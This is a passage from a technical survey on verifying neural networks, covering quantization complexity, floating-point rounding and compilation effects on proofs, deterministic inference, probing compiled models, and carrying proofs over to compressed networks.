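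- **All n clauses true** is ReLU(sum of the clauses − (n − 1)), which is 1 only if every clause is 1.

A few more neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Deciding whether the final output can ever reach 1 then solves the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would solve every problem in NP quickly.

The competition uses the same construction to look for bugs in verifiers. One benchmark encodes 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. The organisers know which puzzles are solvable, so they can tell when a verifier gives a wrong answer.

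### One neuron with and without rounding

If only the weights are rounded, a ReLU network is still piecewise linear in exact arithmetic, so an ordinary verifier can analyse it. Rounding the activations makes verification harder because it turns the sloping part of each ReLU into a staircase. An 8-bit unit can output any whole number from 0 to 255, so it can have up to 256 flat steps where the ReLU has two linear pieces.

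Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −2 and 6, measured in units of one step.

- The ordinary neuron outputs max(0, z), so z = 2.4 gives 2.4.
- The rounded neuron outputs the nearest whole number, limited to the range 0 to 255, so z = 2.4 gives 2.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, derive the narrowest pair of parallel lines around the rounded function and set out the usual pair for ReLU. For this neuron, their formulas give

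ReLU: 0.75z ≤ y ≤ 0.75z + 1.5

rounded: 0.8z − 0.4 ≤ y ≤ 0.8z + 1.6

The gap between the lines is 1.5 for the ReLU and 2.0 for the rounded neuron, which isn't a large difference. Splitting the neuron into its inactive and active cases has a much larger effect.

| Range of z | Gap for the ReLU | Gap for the rounded neuron |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| −2 to 0 (inactive) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 6 (active) | 0 | 1.0 |

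Splitting the ReLU into its active and inactive cases makes it exact, but the active rounded neuron still has seven steps, from 0 to 6. The tightest parallel linear bounds on this neuron are z − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ z + 0.5. To remove all the uncertainty, the verifier would have to treat each step as a separate case.

The leftover uncertainty matters because it accumulates across layers. Suppose two identical neurons both receive z between 0 and 6, and the network outputs the first minus the second, so the true output is always 0. If the neurons are ReLUs, the verifier computes z − z = 0. If they round, it treats their rounding errors as independent, each up to 0.5 in either direction, and can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. To prove that the output stays below 0.5, it has to examine individual steps of the rounding function.

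### Working with bits

A bit-vector solver represents the steps exactly. It is a type of SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. It treats each number as a row of bits and each addition or multiplication as a logic circuit. Rounding down to a multiple of 16, for example, means dropping the last four bits, so 01101101 (109) becomes 0110 (6, standing for 96). The solver can then translate the network, the input region and the forbidden outputs into one large logical formula and search for a solution.

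Such a solver makes no rounding approximations, so a result of "no solution" is a proof about the integer arithmetic it modelled. But it cannot use the shortcut that makes ReLU networks manageable, in which one linear program covers infinitely many inputs. It also has to turn multiplications into large circuits. A quantized network has finitely many inputs, but too many to check one at a time. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

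### Does quantization make the problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the requirement is written as a bit-vector formula. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains harder problems. They concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify than idealized ones and that this helps explain why the tools for verifying them handle only smaller networks. Many readers took the result to mean that rounding moves verification from NP to PSPACE.

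Alsmann and colleagues show that this reading is wrong for a network whose weights are already in its fixed precision. The bad input itself can serve as the certificate. Its numbers have the same bit-width as the weights, so it is short, and checking it takes one run of the network. Verification is therefore in NP. It is NP-complete because the logic puzzle above uses only the weights 0, ±½ and ±1, which even a very coarse format can store.

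The harder case needs two further conditions together:

- **Precision supplied separately.** The problem gives the original weights and, beside them, a number that states how many bits to use. Writing "1,000,000" takes seven digits, but a single value at that precision takes a million bits. A bad input may then be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so it no longer works as a short certificate.
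- **Bit-vector requirements.** A linear requirement compares weighted sums, as in "output 1 must exceed output 2". A bit-vector requirement can also refer to individual bits, as in "outputs 1 and 2 must never have a 1 in the same position".

The PSPACE proof shows why both bitwise requirements and number width matter. It encodes puzzles of the form "for every a and b, is there a c such that ...?" Two "for every" variables give four cases, and the proof writes each variable as a number with one bit per case, so a becomes 0011 and b becomes 0101. The network's input supplies four more bits, one choice of c for each case, and a single bitwise formula checks all four cases at once. With 40 such variables, each number needs 2⁴⁰ bits, about a trillion, but specifying that width in the problem takes only 41 binary digits. A linear requirement could not check the cases in parallel, and the numbers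 in an 8-bit network are too narrow to hold them.

| How the problem states the precision | Linear requirements | Bit-vector requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding, exact fractions | NP-complete | Not classified |
| Weights already in the fixed precision | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bit-width given separately, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit-width given separately, floating-point with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
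| Bit-width given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact difficulty unknown |

In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer requirements alone, but their second row shows that those are not enough. Their argument for linear requirements with a separately stated bit-width relies on a theorem about exact linear programs, and they don't explain in detail why the theorem still applies when the network rounds. Neither point affects the row for 8-bit networks stored as 8-bit numbers, which matters most in practice.

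Henzinger and colleagues pointed out that their bit-vector logic can express more than typical requirements need. Results for other architectures are separate. For example, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) concerns networks that take graphs as input.

### Worst cases and actual speed

Two problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time to solve. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 activation patterns, while ten 8-bit units have up to 256¹⁰ combinations of steps, or about 10²⁴. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the complexity class doesn't reflect the difference between them. A worst-case result also doesn't predict how well a solver will do on a particular network, since most networks don't encode hard logic puzzles.

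The competition benchmark Relusplitter makes networks slower to verify without changing their outputs. It builds an equivalent network in which more neurons can be either active or inactive within the input region, so the verifier has more cases to consider.

#### The 2020 bit-vector experiments

Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit classifier of handwritten digits with 52,650 parameters. They first computed the range of every value in the network, then simplified the solver's task in three ways:

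1. They removed cases that could never occur, such as the upper limit of a neuron that never reaches it.
2. They gave each intermediate value only as many bits as its range needed. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers could need 23 bits, but if its range is −100 to 100, 8 bits are enough.
3. They reused multiplications. If the solver already has 3x, it can get 6x by shifting the bits one place.

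The table shows the share of test images for which the solver reached an answer, with the older encoding and with these changes. The first column gives the maximum amount each pixel was allowed to vary.

| Pixel change | Older encoding | With the three changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 74% |
| 4 | 1% | 56% |

The median time for solved images fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, though the two figures cover different sets of images. Nearly all the improvement came from the first change, which worked out in advance which parts of each staircase a neuron could reach. Without it, the solver finished 88 cases instead of 318. Leaving out either of the other two changes, which made the arithmetic more compact, reduced the total by at most three. On pictures of clothing, a slightly harder dataset, the improved solver solved 87% of images at the smallest pixel change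 and 41% at the largest.

#### Bounding the error in 2026

Debbas and colleagues give up exactness for speed. Their method tracks ranges of values through the original and quantized networks and bounds the difference between the two outputs. The true difference never exceeds this bound, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. They tested ten ACAS Xu networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table averages over the three bit-widths and compares two versions of the method with a method from an earlier tool, QEBVerif. The constrained version adds limits on each neuron's output, such as "between 0 and 6" for the neuron above, and solves linear programs at the end.

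| Radius of the input region | Basic version | Constrained version | QEBVerif's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 in 1 ms | 1.4 in 94 ms | 8.5 in 422 ms |
| 0.051 | 175.0 in 3 ms | 111.9 in 413 ms | 74.0 in 611 ms |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 in 3 ms | 705.6 in 691 ms | 435.0 in 660 ms |

Each entry gives the width of the bound, where smaller is better, and the time taken. For small regions, the constrained version is tighter and faster than the older method, QEBVerif, especially at 6 bits. At 6 bits and a radius of 0.023, its bound was 5.1 wide, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif.

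For larger regions, all three bounds become very wide. The constrained version's bound widens about 500-fold while the radius grows less than ninefold. Most of this width probably comes from the method's approximations rather than real rounding error. At a radius of 0.074, the widths from both new versions changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although 10-bit rounding is 16 times finer. All the tests used regions around a single input point, so they don't show how much the bounds vary from one input point to another.

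Another recent approach keeps the steps exact but describes them with fewer variables. A standard encoding uses one yes-or-no variable per step, or 256 for an 8-bit unit. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) numbers the steps in binary, which takes only eight variables. Eight variables still have 256 combinations, so this encoding shortens the description of the problem but doesn't necessarily reduce the search. The paper's main test used a digit classifier with the same layer sizes as the 2020 one and two-piece units, so the encoding only reduced the variables per unit from two to one.

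### When low precision makes proofs easier

In a binarized (one-bit) network, each hidden neuron outputs one of two values and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. A neuron therefore only has to add, subtract or ignore each input and compare the total with a threshold, which requires no real multiplication. Like a ReLU, each hidden neuron has two cases, and fixing the case for every neuron determines the network's output.

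In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) exactly verified nine binarized classifiers of handwritten digits. They wrote each problem as an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The input region contained images whose total pixel change was at most ε, where turning one black pixel white counts as 1.

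The main improvement is to analyze each layer separately before starting the full search. If a neuron's largest possible total is below its threshold, the neuron is always off, so the program can treat its output as constant. A second step looks for rules relating neurons, such as pairs that can't both be on. The table compares the basic program with the improved one.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Basic program | With both steps |
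|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 | 120 s, no timeouts | 16 s, no timeouts |
| 300, 200, 100 | 612 s, 13 of 46 timed out | 56 s, 2 of 46 timed out |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 1,184 s, 11 of 25 timed out | 68 s, 1 of 25 timed out |

The times are geometric means, with a limit of one hour per problem. Over 445 problems, the average number of cases in the search tree fell from about 9,200 to 7. The largest network has roughly 623,000 weights, about twelve times as many parameters as the 6-bit network from 2020. But the proofs cover only small changes. For the largest network, the maximum ε that the improved program could verify averaged 3.88, a smaller change than turning four pixels from black to white.

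The 2026 competition included larger binarized networks, which recognise traffic signs and have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. Tools had up to eight minutes for each of 45 problems. Their inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved these problems.

Binarized networks are also a poor guide to compressed models. Kim and Luedtke trained their networks with one-bit neurons from the start, whereas rounding an ordinary model to one bit would usually destroy its behaviour. Accuracy can suffer even with suitable training. The one traffic-sign network with only binary parameters classified 81.5% of German signs correctly, compared with 95–96% for the two that kept some ordinary parameters, although its input images were also smaller.

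Low precision can help in a second way when the network uses whole numbers throughout. Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, so a solver's model can match the network exactly. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) quantizes its networks for this reason. Its method multiplies each weight by a power of two, drops the remaining fraction and passes the result to the bit-vector solver Bitwuzla. It uses bit-vectors wide enough to rule out overflow and replaces multiplications with shifts and additions. Negative numbers slowed the solver considerably, so the method also groups the negative terms into a single subtraction.

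### The distance to language models

A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 150,000 times as large as the 6-bit digit classifier and about 13,000 times as large as the largest binarized network that Kim and Luedtke verified. The gap is smaller, but still large, for networks without quantized activations. The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the verification problems for that network allow only one pixel to change.

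Apart from their size, transformers are hard to verify because they multiply activations by one another in attention and use smooth functions where a ReLU network is piecewise linear. In the competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images, the two models have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. Another benchmark, on generated images, also includes vision transformers, but only five input numbers vary. In the language benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the tools verify only a small non-transformer classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters and takes as input 30 numbers derived from the vector. A proof about this classifier doesn't cover the language model that produced the vector.

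The usual methods for quantizing language models, such as GPTQ and AWQ, keep activations in 16-bit floating point, so the models gain neither the two-valued neurons nor the exact integer arithmetic that make some low-precision networks easier to verify. A developer would also have to specify precisely which outputs are forbidden. "The aircraft must not turn left" is easy to write as an inequality between a network's outputs, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the answer must not help someone build a weapon".

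## Compilation, floating-point arithmetic and proofs about deployed models

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a deployed network is compiled code that rounds after almost every operation. These rounding errors are much smaller than those from quantization, but they can still invalidate a proof because it has to hold for every input, including those very close to a decision boundary.

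### What a compiler changes

A compiler fuses neighbouring operations so that the chip doesn't have to write a result to memory and read it back. It also computes in advance anything that doesn't depend on the input. Both steps occur in the earlier example, where (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2. The compiler then generates code for a particular chip, for instance by unrolling loops or processing several numbers at once.

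This last stage can change the order of additions. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of up to thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides large sums among many threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how each thread adds up its own numbers, groups of threads combine their totals, and the groups then combine theirs. The number of threads and the share each one gets determine which numbers are added together first. A program called an autotuner often picks these settings by timing many versions and keeping the fastest. Even a driver update can change the last digits of a result, because the driver sometimes generates the final machine code when it loads a program.

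The order would not matter in exact arithmetic. But a double-precision number has only 53 significant bits, so just above 2⁵³ the representable numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and standard rounding picks 2⁵³. The same three numbers can therefore give two answers:

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, because the 1 disappears in the first addition.
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1, because the large numbers cancel first.

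The same thing happens in single precision (32 bits) at 2²⁴.

### Identical labels on 100 images, flipped labels in 31 models

In the 100-image test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. The labels agreed in every setting. They report that the largest deviation in the outputs ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², depending on the model, compiler and chip. But when they searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for inputs whose label changes after compilation, they found such inputs for 31.

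Both results can be true because a label can flip only when the top two scores are close. If compilation moves each score by at most δ, the gap between them must be 2δ or less. A deviation too small to change the label of an image with scores of 3.2 and 1.1 could flip one with scores of 2.000001 and 2.000000. Ordinary images rarely have scores that close. On full test sets, unmodified classifiers gave the same label before and after compilation for 99.94% to 100% of images. Even at 99.94%, a random sample of 100 images would contain no flips about 94% of the time.

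The search instead adjusted images until the top two scores were almost tied. Near-ties should exist for almost any classifier, since an image that changes gradually from one label to another has to pass through a tie. Finding no flips in the other 69 models therefore doesn't show that they have none. The 31 models fail the standard of equal decisions on every input, but the search gives little evidence of how often users would see a flip.

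The reported deviations also look too small. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so two scores of that size can't differ by only 10⁻¹². The paper's table gives logarithms without naming the base. If they are natural logarithms, the deviations were between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which would fit better with a few flipped labels per 10,000 images.

Language models are more exposed to this problem because they usually run at 16 bits and each answer depends on a long series of token choices, any of which could be a near-tie between tokens. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy a server was, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Yang and colleagues cite a measurement in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model varied by up to nine percentage points with the number of simultaneous requests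 and the number and generation of GPUs.

### How a correct proof can miss the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can defeat a verifier in practice. They used MIPVerify, which is supposed to either prove that no small change to an image alters its label or find a change that does. For several PyTorch implementations of the same network, they found small changes that altered an image's label even though MIPVerify had ruled them out. The implementations had different rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

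*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier would not solve this, because a verifier can correctly bound the outputs of the ideal, real-valued network and still miss outputs of the deployed one. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the ideal network, and practically sound if they cover everything the deployed network might output.

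They make the argument with a very simple network, a sum of fixed numbers. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a range for each value. To allow for rounding, interval arithmetic rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every addition. The table applies this to the three numbers above.

| Order the verifier uses | After the first step | Final interval |
|---|---|---|
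| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 | 0 to 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 1. But a deployed network that may add in either order can output 0 or 1, and the top row's interval does not contain 0. A verifier that adds in the top row's order would prove that the sum is never below 1, which is true of the ideal network but not of the deployed one.

Szász and colleagues prove three general statements about such sums:

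- Whatever order the verifier uses, its interval contains the exact sum.
- If the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest deployed result, its lower bound holds for every order the deployment might use. The same is true of the largest result and the upper bound.
- If the deployment might use any order, there are inputs and verifier orders for which the interval misses a possible output.

If the order in which the deployed model adds numbers is unknown, a verifier therefore has to find the worst order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general, but they haven't proved this. The linear bounds that most leading verifiers use don't avoid the problem, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

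If the order is fixed and the verifier knows it, the bound holds again, because the interval has to contain only one possible deployed result. If the deployed running total lies inside the verifier's interval at one step, the exact result of the next addition lies between the new bounds. Rounding can't move it past those bounds, because the verifier has already rounded them outwards to numbers in the same format. The total therefore stays inside the interval at every step.

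Deliberately built networks can exploit such gaps, and none of the eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested caught every case. Accidental failures seem much rarer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined three normally trained image classifiers that a real-arithmetic verifier had certified. The searches found no certified test image that the 32-bit network labelled differently after a change of the standard size. They did find false certificates for artificially chosen images, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In these models, the safety margin is usually much larger than the rounding error, but a real-arithmetic verifier never checks this.

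### Proofs that include the rounding

Murray adds the missing check to a fast kind of certificate. Let m(x) be the margin that the deployed network computes for an input x, meaning its top score minus a competing score. Let K be a limit on how fast the ideal margin can change as the input changes, and let ε be the largest allowed change. Ignoring rounding, the label is safe if m(x) > Kε. Murray's check is

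m(x) − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The ideal margin at x can be lower than the computed one by up to E₁. Moving to an input within ε of x can lower the margin by up to another Kε, and rounding error there can lower it by up to another E₂. If m(x) is 2.0, K is 5 and ε is 0.3, the certificate holds as long as E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.5.

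These error bounds hold for any order of addition. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the error in a sum of n products is at most about

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

For the three numbers above, u is 2⁻⁵³ and the absolute values add up to about 2⁵⁴, so the error is at most about 6. The computed sum must lie between about −5 and 7. This range includes both 0 and 1, but such a bound can be very loose.

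Murray tested the method on six classifiers at 32 bits. The smallest has 216,000 parameters, and another, HIGGS-1024, has about 4 million. The results in the last column of the table come from also running the model at 64 bits on each test input, which measures part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Model | Inputs certified, ideal arithmetic | With rounding included | With rounding partly measured |
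|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Accounting for rounding reduces verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the change that the certificate allows, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture. Setup takes up to about three minutes per model, and each certificate then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, did much worse in Murray's comparison. On CIFAR-10, it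 kept 7% of the accuracy it could verify in ideal arithmetic, while the new method kept 77%, even though Murray had set ERAN up to undercount the rounding error.

The method can't yet handle the conditions in which most large models run. At 16 bits it certifies nothing, because the error in a long sum can exceed the result. It covers networks of fully connected layers and assumes that every operation follows IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor and left fused operations and specialised chips to future work.

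The matrix units in AI chips don't follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), which builds software copies of the arithmetic in four generations of Nvidia chips and tests them against the hardware. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) develops a model of the arithmetic that a solver can use. It quotes Nvidia's documentation, which leaves the order of addition and the rounding unspecified. Such models could give a verifier the details it needs, but they are based on tests of the chips, not on a specification from the manufacturer.

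#### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and use a general software verifier, which has the rules of floating-point arithmetic built in. This can catch errors that an analysis using exact arithmetic would miss. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as a nonlinearity, never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

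The available tools are not ready for whole networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. On average, a tool solved 11% of the problems correctly and got 3% wrong. The tools correctly solved an average of 42% of the problems on single layers, but only 3% on a set of control networks and none on a set of networks that model how physical systems evolve.

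Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms. Only one tool, PeSCo, declared unsafe programs safe, which it did ten times. This error is more serious for an auditor because it amounts to a false proof. ESBMC solved 162 problems and gave no wrong verdicts, which makes it the best choice of the eight for someone who needs to trust the answer. A correct verdict covers only that C program with its order of operations, not a GPU version of the same network.

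#### Avoiding floating point

Jia and Rinard suggested quantized networks as a solution, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic for the same reason. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so each rounding error has a known maximum. Like whole numbers, they add up to the same total in any order unless something overflows, so a verifier doesn't have to account for how the compiler ordered the additions. Most quantized language models don't benefit, because their activations are still in floating point.

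### Fixing the order of addition

A provider can make its servers always add numbers in the same order, rather than prove something about every possible order. The main obstacle is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. It chooses its kernels (the GPU programs for individual operations) partly by the size of the batch, and different kernels can add the same numbers in different orders. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on the other requests in its batch. A batch-invariant system returns exactly the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch.

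Deterministic inference used to be much slower than ordinary inference. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a Qwen model in 2025. In a speed test, its batch-invariant kernels took about 61.5% longer than ordinary ones. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving system, reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism could cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text with fast kernels, checking it, and redoing the parts that fail.

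The slowdown from deterministic inference has since shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for both training and inference with minimal loss of speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the batch affects the result only through the choice of kernel. Fixing the few settings that determine that choice made each token take 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of two serving systems.

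Providers still have to test for batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of AI agents that write GPU kernels, found violations in 19 of 83 released kernels and similar artifacts. The guarantee is also limited to one setup. The system in *Detent* needs its settings worked out again for a new deployment or software version, and a different GPU may add numbers in a different order.

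Szász and colleagues require the order of operations to be deterministic and known to the verifier. Nvidia's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, and Nvidia doesn't fully disclose its arithmetic. Yang and colleagues worked out its order from experiments and wrote open kernels that matched its results bit for bit on three recent Nvidia chips, apart from cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also built a checker that compares two compiled kernels without running them. It reports that the kernels agree only if they will always return the same bits, but it sometimes fails to recognise kernels that do.

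No verifier can handle a full-size language model yet, so the main benefit of determinism for these models is reproducibility. An auditor can replay a request on the same setup and get exactly the output the user saw. Where exact replay isn't possible, *TAO* (2025) proposes accepting any result within a set tolerance for each operation. This can show that a provider ran the right model, but it can't always determine which answer was correct, since two results within the tolerance may fall on opposite sides of a near-tie.

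### Reading activations from compiled code

Compilation mainly causes problems for interpretability tools by making activations harder to access. The numerical deviations are so small that a frozen probe should give almost the same score as before if it can access the activation it needs, but fused code may never store that activation. In the earlier example, the original program computes 0.1x + 0.3 as an intermediate value, while the compiled one computes 0.1x + 0.2 directly. A probe fitted to the intermediate value would therefore have no input, although here the value would be easy to reconstruct.

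In a transformer, a fused kernel may apply a nonlinearity while the numbers are still in a thread's private memory and write out only the result. FlashAttention, a common family of attention kernels, never writes the full table of attention weights to the GPU's main memory, so a tool that reads attention patterns needs a different implementation of attention. The residual stream is usually easier to reach, because later operations use it again. Methods that use gradients, such as Grad-CAM and attribution patching, may not run at all. Chen and colleagues note that compiled models typically lack the functions for computing gradients.

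A developer can get around this in several ways:

- **Declare the activation as an extra output.** The compiler then has to store it, which may prevent some fusion.
- **Compile the probe together with the model.** The server then only has to return the probe's score, but changing the probe means compiling again.
- **Run the original model on the same text.** This gives full access and can process a finished response in one pass, but it takes extra computing power and delays the alarm. It also reads the original's activations, which is reasonable if compilation is the only change but not if the served model is also quantized.

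Little published work seems to measure how much overhead reading and probing activations adds to an optimized serving system. The probe itself should add little. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits, a linear probe reads 8 kilobytes and does about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model does billions. Losing a fused operation or copying activations from many layers off the GPU could add much more overhead.

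Adding an output can also change how the compiler arranges the other operations, so a version built for auditing may not match the served one bit for bit. An auditor who needs exact agreement has to study the build that users get, and that build must already include the probe's output.

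## Carrying a proof over to a changed model

If a developer rounds a verified network's weights or prunes it, the old proof doesn't cover the new network, and verifying that network from scratch repeats all the heavy computation. An auditor can sometimes avoid this by proving that the new network's outputs stay close to the old one's, or by reusing parts of the old proof.

### The margin rule

Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class leads every other class by at least m throughout a region of inputs, and that the change to the network moves no output by more than d anywhere in that region. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by d and a rival's score rises by d, so

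new lead ≥ m − 2d

The decision is therefore safe if m > 2d. If m is 0.8 and d is 0.3, the correct class still leads by at least 0.2. If d is 0.5, the lower bound on the lead is −0.2, because scores of 1.0 and 0.2 could become 0.5 and 0.7. The decision could still hold, since both scores might rise by 0.5 together and leave the lead at 0.8. If an auditor can bound the change in the lead directly, m only has to exceed that bound.

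d must bound the change in output for every input in the region. The largest change on a test set is only a lower bound on d, and the average change is a weaker one. If the output changes by 3 on one input in 10,000 and by 0.01 on the rest, the average change is still about 0.01. For a compiled network, d must also include rounding differences caused by reordering operations.

An ordinary robustness proof may establish only a very small margin m, because a verifier can stop as soon as its lower bound on the lead rises above zero. It may prove a lead of 0.01 when the real one is 2. A developer who plans to compress a network could set the verifier to prove a larger margin from the start, but this would take more computation.

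*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar rule for changes to the last layer. Let η be the greatest length of the vector entering that layer, and let δ be the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The output vector then moves by at most δη, so the lead, which is a difference between two outputs, changes by at most √2 δη. With m = 0.8 and η = 10, the decision is safe if δ is below about 0.057. In a layer with 500 weights, rounding each one by up to 0.0025 keeps δ below this limit. Compression usually changes every layer, though, which makes d much harder to bound.

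### Running both networks together

Analysing the two networks separately gives a very loose bound d. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting their ranges gives a range of −4.1 to 4.1 for their difference. The actual difference is 0.1x, which ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1.

Differential verification avoids this by running both networks in step and tracking the difference at each neuron. If a neuron outputs h in the original and h′ in the changed network, and its next weight is w in the original and w′ in the changed one, then

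wh − w′h′ = w(h − h′) + (w − w′)h′

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the new weight. Suppose h and h′ both lie between 0 and 10 and differ by at most 0.1, and the weight falls from 2 to 1.9. The difference is then at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2, while subtracting the ranges of the two products would give a bound of 20. At a ReLU, the difference is unchanged if the neuron is active in both networks and becomes zero if it is inactive in both. In other cases the tool may have to approximate. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the input region and tries again.

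Paulsen and colleagues cut the weights of 49 networks, each with 300 to 4,096 hidden neurons, from 32 to 16 bits. Their verifier, ReluDiff, proved 745 of 842 target bounds, compared with 413 for the better of two ordinary verifiers. It did worse on the largest digit classifier, proving only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could change by up to three grey levels.

These bounds are less useful for the margin rule than one would expect from the totals. Cutting weights to 16 bits is much milder than the 4-bit rounding common in language models. For the digit classifiers, the target d was 1, so the original model's lead would have to exceed 2. ReluDiff also bounded only the target class's score, but the rule needs bounds on the rivals' scores too. For networks that also round their activations, d can come from the error bounds of Debbas and colleagues, described earlier.

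*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened ReluDiff's approximations. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) tested pruned networks, some of them trained further after pruning. Its tool, VeryDiff, proved 169 bounds on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and 457 on digit classifiers, compared with 121 and 410 for NeuroDiff. VeryDiff can handle pruning by filling a pruned layer with zeros to match the original, although *SimCert* (2026) states that existing differential tools do not support pruning. *SimCert*'s own certificate is probabilistic, so it can't guarantee a d that holds for every input.

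#### Why the original's confidence matters

An auditor might prefer to prove directly that both networks always choose the same label. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences doesn't help with this and even slows the proof. The margin rule helps explain why, because if the original's top two scores are equal anywhere in the region, m is zero there and no positive d is small enough.

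They therefore require the same label only where the original's confidence is at least p. Every rival then has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the original's lead, measured in scores before the softmax, is at least

m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

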